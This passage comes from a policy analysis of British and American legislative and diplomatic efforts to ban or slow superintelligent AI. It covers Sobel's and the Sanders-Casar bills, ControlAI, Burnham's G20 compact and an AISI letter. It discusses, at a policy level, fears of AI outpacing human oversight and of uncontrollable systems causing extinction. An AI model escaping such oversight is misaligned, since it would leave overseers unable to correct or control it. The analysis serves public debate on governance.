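Sobel introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a short speech but no government time. Its second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November. A debate that day was not guaranteed, because private members' bills wait behind others and the House often runs out of time. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

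Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to make the case in a separate debate. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported that on the evening of 26 October he would ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and an international agreement. But on 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) still described his debate as upcoming and the first on the subject. If that is right, the October debate did not go ahead as planned, and MPs did not debate Sobel's bill on 13 November either.

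The campaign has done better outside the chamber. Clement-Jones told the Lords in January that more than 100 parliamentarians supported ControlAI, and Sobel has since put the number at over 125. He wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency next year, and Burnham has largely met that demand.

### "What about China?"

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, accepts that a ban in one country is not enough, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. He wants Western countries to ban it at home, seek bilateral agreements with others, and back those agreements with "credible deterrence" and their control over chips. He wants a coalition of strong countries, rather than a global regulator, to make sure that nobody else builds it.

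Miotti's plan is a better reply to the race argument than a promise that China would follow a good example. American chip controls have slowed Chinese companies, and a government that feared losing its supplies altogether would have a reason to negotiate. But the controls are already in force, so China can't gain much from an agreement unless the United States relaxes some of them, and relaxing them would give Chinese laboratories the chips to break the agreement. Miotti doesn't explain what "deterrence" would involve. If it means threatening to attack data centres, it has the same drawbacks as the sabotage strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed.

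The plan also puts most of the burden on Washington. Britain can ban superintelligence at home and argue for a coalition, but it doesn't control the supply of advanced chips.

The Sanders-Casar bill would make the United States hold back before China had agreed to anything. The race argument applies more strongly to it than to any other proposal here, because the country in the lead would be the one stopping. Its sponsors partly anticipate this objection. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent other countries from developing superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution.

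The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* in November that Democrats had won both chambers in the midterms and that the Senate and House versions of the bill were still in committee. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January, and President Trump could veto anything it passes.

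### Slowing down together

Demis Hassabis's support for a pause depends on other companies and countries joining in. Baroness Foster told the Lords that he meant every other company and country, so a single refusal would leave his condition unmet. Hunt argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that the offer is a reason for governments to act, because he sees no sign that companies can arrange a pause themselves. Hassabis's offer would be more useful if he named the competitors whose agreement he needs and the proof he would accept.

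In "We Must Pace the Frontier," published in September, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. A company gives up little speed by admitting evaluators, who could later help confirm that it had slowed down. Both companies left the larger sacrifice, a slower pace, for the industry to make together.

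In November, Amodei set out principles for legislation. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, they include risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development. A law would bind careless companies as well as careful ones, which would address the problem Anthropic blamed when it dropped its promise to pause, but an American law would not bind Chinese companies.

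Miotti goes too far in arguing that a slower pace "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". Suppose companies are two years from building a system they can't control, and researchers need three years to learn how to control it. Halving the pace of development would give the researchers four years, which is enough. If they need ten years, or if nobody can ever control such a system, Miotti is right that slowing down only postpones the disaster.

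Some people who build frontier AI want more than a slower pace. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned, as Miotti reports, that the developers of superintelligence think it could wipe out humanity this decade. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. Scholz thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. These statements deserve some weight because they go against the interests of the speakers' employers and perhaps their own, but a few people who chose to speak out can't show what most of their colleagues believe.

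Beijing did not welcome Amodei's essay. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The article also quotes Xi Jinping saying that AI will "always remain under human control". Neither remark commits China to anything, but Xi's words are very close to the principle that Burnham wants other countries to accept.

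### Diplomacy so far

In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, and promised to encourage superintelligence rather than restrain it. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Burnham, speaking a few hours later, offered Britain as an "honest broker" to help draw up a single set of global principles and standards. Burnham based the offer on Britain's ties with America, Europe, China, India and the Commonwealth, and on its seat on the Security Council. Unlike Kendall, he did not argue that Britain's influence depended on having globally leading AI companies.

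Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, urged the government to join the Norwegian and Finnish initiative on frontier AI. He called its supporters, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, Britain's "natural allies". He thought ministers wanted to stay in step with Washington partly because AISI has special access to American models. If so, Britain gives up some of its freedom to join other countries' efforts in order to keep that access. Burnham replied that the G20 plan would bring such initiatives together. An honest broker may have good reason not to join one side early, but Britain can't claim to be neutral if it stays out mainly to please the United States.

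The American and Chinese governments have opened a dialogue on AI despite Trump's speech. Neither has offered to stop anything, so Baroness Neville-Jones may still be right that a moratorium is out of reach while he is President. The two governments could start with smaller matters, such as warning each other about accidents, and that practice would make it easier for their officials to discuss limits later.

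### Has Burnham given up the race argument?

Burnham went further before the Liaison Committee of senior MPs on 30 November, when he read out passages from a letter AISI had sent him over the weekend. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, AISI wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this is speeding up, though how far it will go is highly uncertain. AISI also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

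The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails" for the planned Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

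AISI will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Hughes reports that the government had already threatened AI companies with legislation if they were not open about new models.

Burnham has added guardrails to the race argument but kept its conclusion that Britain should take part in frontier AI. He did not call for a pause, and the Prime Minister's Office still describes AI as a source of better healthcare, good jobs and growth. Narayan's September statement had also combined an ambition to build AI with a warning that people's ability to understand and control it must keep up.

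He has, however, dropped its premise that rivals will continue whatever anyone does, since someone who believed that would have no reason to use a G20 presidency to try to change how they proceed. Burnham also gives the dangers of AI itself much more weight than Kendall did. He treats Britain as able to influence the race by bringing other countries together, which is a more plausible role for a middle power than helping to decide who wins.

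The compact is weaker than the speech that introduced it. Burnham called for a "line in the sand", but the published guardrails set no level of ability at which development must stop. Governments would learn from reporting and independent checks that a system was dangerous, but a company could report everything honestly and continue development. The first guardrail could go further if interpreted strictly, because requiring that people be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in would forbid any system that nobody could control. This would in effect be a conditional ban on uncontrollable superintelligence, though governments would still have to agree on how a developer proves control before building the system.

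Time is also short. Leaders are due to agree the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after Burnham's warning. Narayan reported AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow more than fivefold in a year. If AISI's fears are right, the G20 will be negotiating over much more capable systems than those that alarmed Burnham.

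The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block any clause requiring American companies to stop. Burnham would then have to choose between a weaker compact that included the United States and a stronger one that did not. The stronger compact might put AISI's access to American models at risk.
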